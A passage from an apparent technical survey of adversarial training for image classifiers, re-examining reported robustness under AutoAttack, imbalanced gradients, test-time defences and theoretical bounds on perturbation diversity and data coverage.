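| FAB, nine target classes | 44.75% | 38.48% | 38.99% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, nine target classes | 44.28% | 37.29% | 37.54% |
| All four attacks | 44.04% | 36.64% | 36.45% |

Under AutoAttack, feature scattering loses 24 points of robust accuracy and adversarial interpolation loses 32, while PGD training loses 3. This leaves both coupled methods more than 7 points below PGD training. They still provide protection, since an ordinarily trained network has no robust accuracy under PGD at this budget, and they are about 3 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images. But AutoAttack does not confirm the large gain in robustness that the original papers claimed.

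The comparison with PGD training doesn't depend on one unusually strong baseline. In later tests by other researchers, a separately trained and larger PGD network kept 44.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Early stopping widens the gap. The early-stopped network that Rice and colleagues released, also a larger one, kept 53.42% accuracy.

The Square Attack results also show a classic sign of gradient masking. The attack has no access to the network's gradients, yet it is stronger than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy against both coupled methods. It is about 8 points weaker than Auto-PGD against PGD training.

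Choosing a target class strengthened attacks far more against the coupled methods than against PGD training. Feature scattering had 48.96% accuracy under untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, almost 12 points higher than under the targeted version. For PGD training, the difference was less than 2 points. This is possibly because label smoothing pushes the wrong classes towards similar scores, which give an untargeted search little information about which class is easiest to reach.

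The same tests include two networks from Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training, which moves an image towards a target label instead of a partner's features. Their robust accuracy was 29.35% and 26.93%, compared with 36.45% for adversarial interpolation, so a partner's features may be a better target than a class. But the bilateral networks were also about 2.5 points more accurate on clean images, so some of the difference may come from a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

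### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation for the large gap between PGD and stronger attacks. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x(z_{\max}-z_y)=\nabla_x z_{\max}+\nabla_x(-z_y)$$

The first term raises the score of the leading wrong class, and the second lowers the score of the correct class. When the two point in different directions and one is much larger, the larger one determines the attack's direction. Cross-entropy has the same weakness, because it also contains the term $-z_y$.

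Suppose an attack can only brighten or darken a whole image, by up to 8 levels. The correct class scores 5 and its closest rival scores 3. Each level of brightening lowers the correct score by 0.3 and the rival's by 0.1, so the attack brightens the image to narrow the gap. At the limit, the scores are 2.6 and 2.2, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Darkening widens the gap at first, but after a few levels the rival's score climbs steeply to 7 while the correct score levels off at 6, and the network misclassifies the image. The rival's gradient alone would have led the attack to darken the image, but the correct class's larger gradient outweighed it.

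Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio. They consider only the pixels at which the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the sizes of the margin gradient where the first term is larger, giving $r_1$, and where the second is larger, giving $r_2$. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{GIR}=\max\Big\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big\}$$

A ratio of 1 means perfect balance, and sums of 6 and 2 give a ratio of 3. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation had much higher ratios than PGD training. But the ratio does not predict robustness. Some networks with high ratios withstood strong attacks better than networks with lower ratios.

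#### The margin decomposition attack

To get around the imbalance, Ma and colleagues developed the margin decomposition attack. In each run, the first 20 steps follow only one of the two terms, and the remaining 80 follow the full margin loss. Each restart begins with the other term. In the brightness example, a run that starts with the rival's term darkens the image and finds the error.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PGD training | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
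|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps and 5 restarts | 45.32% | 69.35% | 73.05% |
| Margin decomposition | 44.70% | 42.16% | 45.07% |
| Margin decomposition, one wrong class at a time | 44.49% | 36.72% | 37.54% |
| Ensemble with margin decomposition | 44.45% | 36.25% | 36.55% |

The basic version of the attack already lowers robust accuracy by about 27 points for each coupled method and by less than 1 for PGD training. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowers both coupled methods to about the accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Because two groups using different attacks got nearly the same figures, the drop is unlikely to be specific to AutoAttack.

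In tests by Ma and colleagues, six of 17 networks had robust accuracy more than 2 percentage points lower under the margin decomposition attack than under the strongest other untargeted attack. The six were trained with different methods: feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, bilateral adversarial training, MMA, Sense and JARN-AT1. MMA maximises the distance to the decision boundary, Sense stops perturbing an image once its loss reaches a threshold, and JARN-AT1 trains the network's input gradients to resemble images.

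Common fixes for a failed attack helped little. Under PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, accuracy on 1,000 test images was still 64.10% for feature scattering and 70.70% for adversarial interpolation. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made the attack weaker. Random sampling found no errors among images that PGD had failed to attack.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual warning signs of masked gradients cannot reveal the imbalance. That seems too strong, because the Square Attack, a black-box attack, beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on two of the same networks. The black-box attack they used, SPSA, did not beat PGD, so the result of this check depends on the choice of black-box attack.

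SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and its estimates were also misleading. Against feature scattering, it succeeded on 28.2% of images with its usual loss and on 45.6% with the losses from margin decomposition. The misleading direction is therefore a property of the loss around each image, and an attacker doesn't avoid it by ignoring the network's own gradients.

#### Label smoothing as a suspected cause

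Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training all adjust the training labels, which Ma and colleagues class as label smoothing. They argue that because smoothing gives the wrong classes equal target probabilities, the scores of those classes respond less to changes in the image, and the correct-class term dominates. They tested this by adding label smoothing of 0.5 to two kinds of training that do not use coupled perturbations.

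| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clean images with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD training with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained network under PGD attack by 5.8 points without making the network more robust. It even gave a network with no adversarial training an apparent robust accuracy of almost 11%. Zhang and Wang's network trained on random noise had 18.3% accuracy under PGD-100, and much of that may come from the same effect.

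Label smoothing does not explain the whole fall. PGD training with smoothing loses 6.6 points of accuracy when margin decomposition replaces PGD as the attack, about a quarter of what feature scattering loses. Ma and colleagues suggest that PGD perturbations partly counteract smoothing because they push images towards particular wrong classes, which keeps those classes' scores from becoming uniform. Feature scattering does not aim at wrong classes, so smoothing may affect it more. Training feature scattering without smoothing and comparing the two attacks again would test this. Imbalance also appears to have other causes, as in MMA, Sense and JARN-AT1.

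### Adaptive Auto Attack

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that uses the results of earlier runs to choose its starting points. The first run sets its starting directions with random weights on the class scores, as DIP-FAT does in training. The attack records which weights led to errors, and later runs favour weights with the same signs. At each restart, it also drops the images with the lowest losses, so that it spends its steps on images the model is more likely to misclassify.

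Liu and colleagues added these two changes to a basic iterative attack and gave every version 500 steps per image. The original attack left feature scattering with 55.00% robust accuracy. Learned starts lowered this to 38.24%, and dropping hard images lowered it to 36.70%. The fall was large because the basic attack was weak; AutoAttack had already reached almost the same level. In the main comparison, the full adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy to 36.31% for feature scattering and 36.21% for adversarial interpolation, only 0.2 to 0.3 points below AutoAttack. It needed about 11 million forward passes through each network, compared with 30 million for AutoAttack.

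The attack's starting direction matters much more for adversarial interpolation than for most methods. The method's robust accuracy was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with learned directions, and 55.47% with the reverse of the learned directions. For another method, self-adaptive training, all three figures were between 53.3% and 53.6%.

On some networks, successful attacks tended to begin by raising the correct class's score, although one would expect them to lower it. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking. Ma and colleagues had found a matching example in the adversarial interpolation network, where the margin loss for one image stayed flat in the direction that lowered the correct class's score but rose sharply in the opposite direction.

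### The matching experiment under stronger attacks

The matching experiment used only FGSM, PGD and CW, which overstate the full method's robustness by at least 24 points. A 10-point gain from optimal transport could therefore be real, or it could arise because optimal transport makes weaknesses harder for these attacks to find.

Two features of the results favour the second explanation. First, the gain over self-matching shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 13.0 points under PGD-20 to 12.6 under PGD-100 and 10.0 under CW-100. Second, accuracy falls further from PGD-100 to CW-100 with optimal transport (8.0 points) than with self-matching (5.4) or uniform matching (3.3). Against the PGD-trained model, CW-100 is slightly weaker than PGD-100. If the difference between the two attacks is a rough guide to how many adversarial examples PGD misses, it misses the most with optimal transport.

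The self-matched network had 50.6% accuracy under CW-100, and the full method has 36.64% under AutoAttack. If the self-matched network's accuracy fell by less than 14 points from CW-100 to AutoAttack, the ranking would reverse. The full method's accuracy fell by 24 points between the same attacks, so either outcome is plausible. All three versions use label smoothing, so smoothing alone does not explain the gap between them, but it could interact with the matching.

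The result from uniform matching has the same weakness, because uniform matching and self-matching scored equally but might differ under AutoAttack. Retesting all three networks with AutoAttack would show whether matching images to one another adds robustness within feature scattering. Even a clear gain would have to be weighed against the full method's score, which is 7 points below that of PGD training.

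### ATLD and corrections at test time

ATLD's reported robust accuracy is higher than feature scattering's, but it is harder to check because ATLD shifts each image before classifying it. The table gives Qian and colleagues' results for the version with the full shift. The RayS attack uses only the predicted label, while the joint attack uses gradients from both the classifier and the discriminator.

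| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.42% | 63.17% |
| PGD-20 | 79.48% | 53.26% |
| Joint attack, 20 PGD steps | 80.4% | 53.95% |
| CW-100 | 75.20% | 49.77% |
| RayS | 70.60% | 41.98% |
| AutoAttack | 70.49% | 31.09% |

The 70.49% under AutoAttack would be remarkable. It is almost twice the figure for feature scattering and above the 65.88% of the strongest other network in the comparison, which had additional training data. ATLD+, the variant with the limited shift, did about as well on CIFAR-10, with 70.60%. On CIFAR-100, however, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by almost 19 points more than CW-100 did, compared with about 5 points more on CIFAR-10.

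Several results suggest that the attacks did not find ATLD's weak points. Qian and colleagues designed the joint attack to account for the correction, but ATLD was slightly more accurate under it than under ordinary PGD, which uses less information. On SVHN, ATLD classified 85.85% of clean images correctly but 89.07% of those altered by FGSM. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the true robust accuracy cannot be higher than the clean accuracy. ATLD probably scored higher on the attacked images because the shift damages some clean images but often undoes the attack on altered ones.

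AutoAttack was not designed for defences that change their inputs at test time, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, excludes models that run an optimisation during inference. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, explain how such a defence can seem robust by accident. AutoAttack stops once it has changed the prediction, even by a narrow margin, and returns the original image when it fails. If a researcher computes these perturbations on the underlying classifier and then applies them to the whole system, a small correction can undo many of them. For one defence, this procedure gave 60.9% robust accuracy. An attack that kept increasing the error after the prediction had changed gave 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier without the defence.

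Croce and colleagues retested nine defences of this kind with attacks suited to each, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case. For one defence, which they attribute to Qian and colleagues (2021), their attack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%, with a budget of 8/255. The defence takes a single gradient step at test time and uses a second network trained together with the classifier. This description fits ATLD, but 65.07% does not match the AutoAttack figures in the ATLD paper, so Croce and colleagues may have tested an earlier version.

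The same entry lists 7.7% robust accuracy for the classifier without its correction. If the classifier is ATLD's, the correction adds about 5 points, and training on the discriminator's perturbations leaves the network far less robust than PGD training. By contrast, ATLD without the correction generally beat feature scattering in Qian and colleagues' own ablation, but they tested this under FGSM, PGD and CW. The entry also reports that classification takes four times as long with the correction, whereas Qian and colleagues measured no difference.

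## Mathematical results on diversity and coverage

The robust accuracies of the coupled methods changed greatly with the attack. Theorems do not depend on the choice of attack in this way, but they depend on their assumptions and may be too loose to explain why one method beats another. The theorems on diversity are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. One bound improves when perturbations are more diverse, but another improves when they are less spread out.

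### A bound that improves with diversity

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of ATLD, make the main theoretical claim for diversity in *Perturbation diversity certificates robust generalization*. They suggest that robust overfitting may result from using labels to search for perturbations. Like Zhang and Wang, they argue that label-guided perturbations leave the perturbed data unevenly distributed. Their method looks for perturbations that are diverse as well as adversarial, to make the perturbed data more homogeneous. They prove that promoting diversity can give a better bound on robust generalisation. Since homogeneity is a property of the whole perturbed data set, the argument seems to concern diversity across inputs more than differences between perturbations of one image.

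A method with a better bound can still have a higher error. Suppose two methods have robust test errors of 50% and 55%, and a theorem gives upper bounds of 300% for the first and 200% for the second. The second method has the better bound but the higher error, and neither bound is informative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For the theorem to explain why one method beats another, the better method's bound would have to be below the other's actual error. Bounds for networks with millions of weights are rarely that tight.

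A network can also have a small generalisation gap and poor robustness. A network with 95% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 45 points. One with 55% and 48% has a gap of only 7 points but is less robust on new images.

Qian and colleagues report better results than PGD training and feature scattering on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under attacks that include PGD and CW. Testing with these two attacks overestimated feature scattering's robustness on CIFAR-10 by at least 24 points, so outperforming it under the same attacks is weak evidence of greater robustness. The bound does not resolve this problem, because it does not show whether the attacks found the worst perturbations.

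*Improving Robust Generalization with Diverging Spanned Latent Space* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also derives a bound from relations between samples. It compares the similarity of every pair of clean images with the similarity of the same pair after an attack, and shows that reducing the difference tightens the bound. Suppose two clean images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If an attack moves the features to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the similarity rises to 0.96. If it moves them to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the similarity stays at 0, although both have moved a long way.

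This bound favours networks that preserve the relations between images under attack, whether or not the perturbations are diverse. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, so comparing every pair during training would be impractical. Dou and colleagues therefore reduce the difference indirectly, by making the features of adversarial examples span a larger space as a whole than their subspaces do separately.

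### A bound that worsens with dispersion

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, link robust overfitting to an increase in within-input diversity. They treat PGD as an operation $Q$ that takes a starting point near an image $x$ and returns the end point of the search. They start two searches from $x+\rho$ and $x+\rho'$, where ρ and ρ′ are independent random noise within the budget. The local dispersion is the average squared distance between the end points:

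$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\big\|Q(x+\rho)-Q(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2$$

The dispersion is close to the average distance between perturbations that Dong and colleagues measured for ADT. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, it is at most about 6.05, which it reaches when every pixel value is equally likely to rise or fall by the full 8/255.

Tian and Mao then bound the generalisation gap of a model trained in the ordinary way on $n$ perturbed images. With probability at least $1-\tau$,

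$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[V]}+\frac{2\beta\sqrt d\,\epsilon}{\sqrt n}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\tau)}{2}}+1\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and β is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with straight-line distance. The dispersion appears only in the first term.

The proof assumes that every real image is a noisy copy of an anchor, an image whose correct label does not change under random noise within the budget. If a training image and a test image share an anchor and the dispersion is small, their perturbed versions are close together, so the model should treat them alike. This intuition applies only if the test image has a close neighbour in the training set, and few photographs do.

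#### The experiments on dispersion

Tian and Mao saved several checkpoints of a network during PGD training. For each checkpoint, they perturbed all the training and test images against it, trained a fresh network on the perturbed training images without further attacks, and measured the fresh network's error on the perturbed test images. On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low.

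The average dispersion also rose on both CIFAR data sets, while the perturbed images moved closer to the originals. Perturbations that become shorter but lie further apart must point in more varied directions. If two perturbations have length 1.5 and are 1.0 apart, their cosine similarity is 0.78. If they shorten to 1.4 and move 1.2 apart, their cosine similarity falls to 0.63. Tian and Mao suggest that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorises its perturbed training images, so that nearby starting points lead in different directions. If so, greater dispersion would be a symptom of overfitting.

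Label leaking is another possible explanation. The searches used the true labels of the test images too, so a fresh network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Its early error was 3.6%, no higher than the roughly 4% the paper reports for ordinary training on clean images. The error may have risen later because more varied perturbations reveal the label less consistently. Repeating the experiment with perturbations generated without the true label would test this.

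#### The tightness of the dispersion bound

The bound does not explain the size of the increase. If β and $B$ stay fixed, raising the dispersion from zero to its maximum increases the bound by a factor of at most 2.4, because the other two terms do not change. The measured error on CIFAR-10 rose by a factor of 6.6, so something else, such as β, must also have changed.

Applying the theorem to a trained network is also a problem because, as printed, it concerns one loss function that does not depend on the training sample. For such a function, the standard Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that does not involve dispersion and is smaller than the theorem's last term alone. With 50,000 images and τ = 0.05, that limit is about 0.006$B$, compared with 0.020$B$ for the last term.

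A trained network depends on the sample, so a bound for it must hold for every function that training could produce. The theorem's bound cannot hold for every function that satisfies its conditions. For example, a loss that is 0 at every perturbed training image and grows with distance to the nearest one can satisfy the conditions, but in high dimensions its generalization gap shrinks far more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that dispersion and overfitting rise together, though they do not show which causes the other.

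### Whether the two diversity bounds conflict

Two upper bounds can move in opposite directions without contradicting each other, since the true value may lie below both. These two also bound different quantities. Qian and colleagues address robust generalisation, whereas Tian and Mao bound the ordinary generalisation gap of a model trained on images that another network's perturbations have already altered.

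The two kinds of spread can also vary separately. If training always brightens grey image A and always darkens grey image B, the perturbations differ between images but the local dispersion is 0. A method could therefore satisfy both arguments by making perturbations differ between images while keeping them consistent for each image.

The arguments do conflict for methods that vary the perturbations of a single image. ADT's perturbations of an image are about 25% further apart than PGD's. This would raise the dispersion term by about the same percentage if the other quantities stayed fixed, yet ADT was slightly more robust in most comparisons. Low dispersion alone is also not enough, because a search that always returns the clean image has zero dispersion but provides no adversarial training.

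### Counting boxes

With a budget of 8/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the allowed perturbations of an image form a box that is 16/255 wide in each dimension. About 15.9 boxes fit along a side of length 1, so filling a d-dimensional unit cube takes about 15.9^d boxes. The last column assumes that the 50,000 boxes, one for each CIFAR-10 training image, do not overlap.

| Dimension | Boxes needed, by volume | Largest share that 50,000 boxes can fill |
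|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 | 100% |
| 4 | 65,000 | 77% |
| 5 | 1 million | 5% |
| 10 | 10¹² | 0.000005% |

In the full 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of boxes has almost 3,700 digits. But most points in that cube look like noise, and a classifier does not need to cover them. If natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, its dimension matters more than the number of pixel values.

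The number of boxes needed also depends on the extent of the surface. If images vary in ten independent directions but cover only a quarter of the range in each, about a million boxes suffice instead of 10¹². Images may also cluster, and a few boxes could then cover a large share of the data distribution. Counting boxes therefore makes complete coverage of all natural images implausible, but it does not determine the share that adversarial training covers.

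### Balls around a low-dimensional surface

An attacker can also move off a low-dimensional manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2018 that balls around samples can cover such a manifold while filling very little of its neighbourhood.

The reason is easiest to see for a flat square. A ball of radius ε around a sample is widest at the surface and narrows with height. At a height of 0.9ε, it reaches only 0.44ε sideways, and at ε it is a single point. When there are many directions off the surface, almost all the volume of the neighbourhood lies near its outer edge, where the balls are narrow. With 10 directions, 65% of the volume lies above a height of 0.9ε, and with 500, virtually all of it does.

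If $n$ samples lie on a flat two-dimensional surface of area $A$ in $d$ dimensions, comparing the volumes gives

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the neighbourhood}}\ \le\ \frac{2\pi}{d}\cdot\frac{n\epsilon^2}{A}$$

In the experiments on planes that preceded the tests of Voronoi constraints, the balls around the training points were just large enough to cover the squares. Ignoring the edges, this makes $n\epsilon^2/A$ about one half, so the share is at most $\pi/d$. This bound is 26% with 10 directions off the squares ($d=12$) and 0.6% with 500 ($d=502$).

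PGD-trained networks still scored 0.94 and 0.87 in those two cases, even though moving a test point straight off its square took it outside all the balls. Much of the measured robustness must therefore have come from how the networks behaved in regions that no training perturbation could reach.

The result also depends on how the budget measures distance. If the budget limits the change to each pixel value, the balls are boxes. When the flat surface runs parallel to the pixel axes, each box is as wide at its outer edge as at the surface, so boxes that cover the surface also fill its whole neighbourhood. When the surface lies at another angle, the boxes leave gaps. The coverage shortage under straight-line distance therefore does not automatically carry over to the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

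### Sampling requirements for a classifier without a fixed form

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study binary classifiers that can divide the input space in any way. They compare the most robust such classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unperturbed data. They measure the difference by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point in one classifier's region lies from the other's region. A small area far from the other region can make this distance large, even if it contains hardly any data.

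With unlimited data, they prove that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. For ε = 8/255, √ε is about 0.18 and ε is about 0.03. If the model is flexible enough, robustness to small perturbations therefore doesn't have to move the boundary far.

With finite data, their guarantee requires a number of samples of order

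$$n\ \gtrsim\ \epsilon^{-Cd},\qquad \tfrac32<C<3$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data. If $C$ is 2, this is roughly the number needed for a sample to land in every ball of size ε². Leaving out the unstated constants, a budget of 8/255 requires between 32,000 and 1 billion samples in 2 dimensions, and between about 4 × 10²² and 10⁴⁵ in 10. Morris and colleagues also give a less demanding rule of thumb, $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^d$, based on having a sample in every ball of size ε. This comes to about 3,500 in 2 dimensions and 4 × 10¹⁵ in 10.

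These sample sizes are sufficient for the proof, but fewer samples might give the same accuracy. The finite-data setting also assumes that both classes have a positive density everywhere in the region, so any kind of image could occur with either label. This assumption poorly describes image classes such as cats and lorries.

The classifier in the finite-data problem assigns labels only to the sampled points. It has no built-in rule, such as a straight boundary, for extending what it learns in one region to another, so dense sampling matters most for this kind of classifier. A neural network restricts the possible boundaries and may need far fewer samples, although its restrictions may be wrong for the data.

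### More data without coverage

Robustness can also require more samples for a reason unrelated to gaps. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse two classes that follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions in $d$ dimensions. With a suitable amount of noise, one training sample is enough for high accuracy on clean data. However, any learning algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as √d, up to a logarithmic factor, to be accurate against perturbations with a fixed budget per coordinate.

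A linear classifier makes the reason visible. It computes the score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights, and predicts a class from the score's sign. The strongest perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts the correct class, which lowers the correct class's score by

$$\epsilon\|w\|_1=\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

Random errors in the weights largely cancel out in the score of a clean input, but not in this sum, because the attacker can exploit each one.

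Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates, and the two class averages are +1 and −1 in every coordinate. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The classifier multiplies each training sample by its label and uses the average as its weights. The table gives typical scores for the correct class, which have to stay above 0.

| Training samples | Score on a clean input | Reduction by the attack | Score after the attack | Robust accuracy |
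|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | about 56% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 4,200 | almost 100% |

Accuracy on clean inputs is above 99.9% in every row. The extra samples help because averaging over them reduces the errors in the weights. They do not fill the gaps between training samples, since two samples of the same class typically differ by about 7 in each coordinate and the perturbation budget is only 0.5. In the last row, robust accuracy is almost 100% even though virtually no new input lies within that budget of a training sample.

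The amount of data needed also depends on the distribution. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers face a similar obstacle. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value avoids it, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. This kind of protection is possible on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black and white, but not on natural photographs.

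*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 57 papers, also concludes that models need more training samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. It connects robustness to the data's class density, which correlates with robust accuracy in the work it reviews, and to the data's concentration, which describes how quickly a region of errors grows when it expands by a small distance.

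Concentration of measure can leave a model vulnerable even where samples are dense. For data with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 independent Gaussian directions, a typical input lies about 55 from the centre. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of a misclassified input. If it errs on only 0.01%, at least 82% still lie within that distance. Real images may not be distributed like this, but the example shows that a successful attack close to an input does not prove that the input lies in a sparse region.

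### The distributionally robust certificate

A guarantee for new data is possible without covering the input space. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) considers an attacker who can change the whole data distribution $P_0$ to any distribution $P$ within an optimal transport distance of ρ. The paper's experiments measure how far an input moves by squared Euclidean distance, and the attacker cannot change labels.

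The training method is the penalised search that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later extended with a shared search. Let $\phi_\lambda(x,y)$ be the highest value that the search objective, the loss minus λ times the squared distance moved, can reach for an input $x$ with label $y$. A larger λ corresponds to smaller perturbations. With high probability over the choice of training data, the worst average loss satisfies

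$$\max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+e_n$$

where $W$ is the optimal transport distance and $e_n$ is an error term that accounts for the finite sample.

Suppose every training input has a loss of 0.5 that rises by 0.8 for each unit of movement, and λ is 2. The attacker's best move is 0.2, which raises the loss by 0.16 and incurs a penalty of 0.08, so $\phi_\lambda$ is 0.58. The average squared distance is 0.04. If ρ is set to this value, the certificate without its error term is 0.08 + 0.58 = 0.66, which equals the loss after the move. If ρ is 0.16, the certificate is 0.90, but the attacker can raise the loss only to 0.82. The certificate is therefore tight at the level of robustness that the training search reaches and looser at others.

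To compute $\phi_\lambda$ reliably, the loss must be smooth in the input and λ must be large enough that the function being maximized has a single peak. The common ReLU activation is not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues use a smoother one. On MNIST, their setting gave a single peak for 98% of the training data. For larger perturbations, the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training, and they report that it then does worse than other heuristics.

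The error term is the main obstacle to using the certificate. It depends on the size of the model class and, for a network, grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to samples. With 10 million weights and 50,000 images, that root is about 14, and further constants multiply it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the error term out when they plot the certificate against measured losses. Their method also gives a bound without this term, but it holds only for a given set of test inputs.

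The certificate extends to new inputs because the model can represent only a limited range of functions. The distance between training samples does not appear in it, so a simple enough model could have a useful guarantee despite large gaps in the data.

However, the guarantee applies to the average loss. If 1% of inputs lie in blind spots and the loss cannot exceed 10, complete failure on all of them adds at most 0.1 to the average. The guarantee can therefore hold for the whole distribution while every input in a sparse region is vulnerable. Computing the test-set version of the guarantee for isolated inputs alone would give a more relevant limit.

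### Covering and extrapolation

Covering the data is enough for robustness only if the protected regions are large enough. If a network correctly classifies every input within a distance $R$ of a training sample, a new input of the same class at distance $r$ from that sample is guaranteed protection only against changes of up to $R-r$. For example, if training protects image A (brightness 100) against changes of up to 8, it protects brightnesses from 92 to 108. An image of brightness 103 can then brighten by only 5 before it leaves this range. Guaranteeing this image protection against changes of up to 8 would require protecting A against changes of up to at least 11.

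The usual practice of training and testing with the same budget therefore gives no full guarantee for any new input that differs from its nearest training sample. The box counts understate how many boxes a guarantee needs, because they ensure only that each new input lies inside a box, and its perturbed versions may lie outside.

Covering is not necessary, though, if the model extrapolates correctly. Suppose the true classes are dark and bright greys, divided at a brightness of 150. Training a network on A and B (brightness 200) with a budget of 8 covers only 34 of the 256 brightness levels. If the network places its boundary at 150, it withstands changes of up to 8 at 239 levels, including all those between 108 and 142. The remaining 17 levels lie too close to the true boundary for any accurate classifier to protect. If the true boundary were at 120 instead, the same network would misclassify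 many greys even without an attack.

Real networks must extrapolate a great deal. The early-stopped network that Rice and colleagues released withstands AutoAttack on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Two different photographs are almost never within 8 levels of each other at all 3,072 colour values, so the perturbation budgets around the training images cover few test images and cannot account for most of that robustness. None of these theorems predicts which uncovered images a network's extrapolation will fail on.

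## Robustness of test inputs far from the training data

In the blind-spot study, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training fails mostly on test images far from the training data. They compared attack success on test images at different distances from that data, and also attacked images after slightly changing their contrast and brightness.

### Attack success at different distances

Zhang and colleagues used networks trained with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured each test image's distance from the training data as its average distance to the five nearest training images in feature space. The features came from the first fully connected layer for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and from the last pooling layer for CIFAR-10.

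They sorted the test images into bins by distance, attacked the correctly classified images in each bin and calculated the share of successful attacks. They used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimizes the largest change to any pixel, because it found smaller perturbations than PGD. To guard against gradient masking, they started the attack both from the image with added noise and from a blank grey image. An attack counted as successful if it changed the prediction within the budget used in training.

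On all three data sets, attack success tended to rise with distance from the training data. A network trained on German traffic signs showed the same trend. On CIFAR-10, the trend remained when distance was averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

The trend also appeared when Zhang and colleagues measured distances with features from an ordinarily trained network instead of the network under attack, which reduces the risk of circularity. However, they show the trend in bar charts without a correlation coefficient, and some of the most distant bins had too few images to calculate a success rate.

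The CIFAR-10 attack also missed some vulnerable images. The network classified 87.0% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeded on 37.9% of those, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 54%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 20-step PGD attack that reduces robust accuracy to below 50%. A stronger attack could change the shape of the trend if the missed images are mostly near the training data or mostly far from it. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a robust accuracy of 88.7%, close to that under the strongest attack known at the time.

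They also write that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. By their figures, 46% of the test images are either misclassified or open to attack, so they seem to count all of these as blind spots, regardless of distance from the training data. But if every vulnerable image counts as a blind spot, the link between blind spots and vulnerability is true by definition.

### Comparison of data sets

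Zhang and colleagues also compared whole data sets, using the divergence between training and test images, averaged over the classes, and a normalised form of the distance above. Perturbation budgets are given for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 (8/255) |
| Divergence, adversarially trained features | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
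| Divergence, ordinarily trained features | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Normalised distance | 0.423 | 0.399 | 0.672 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| Attack success | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |

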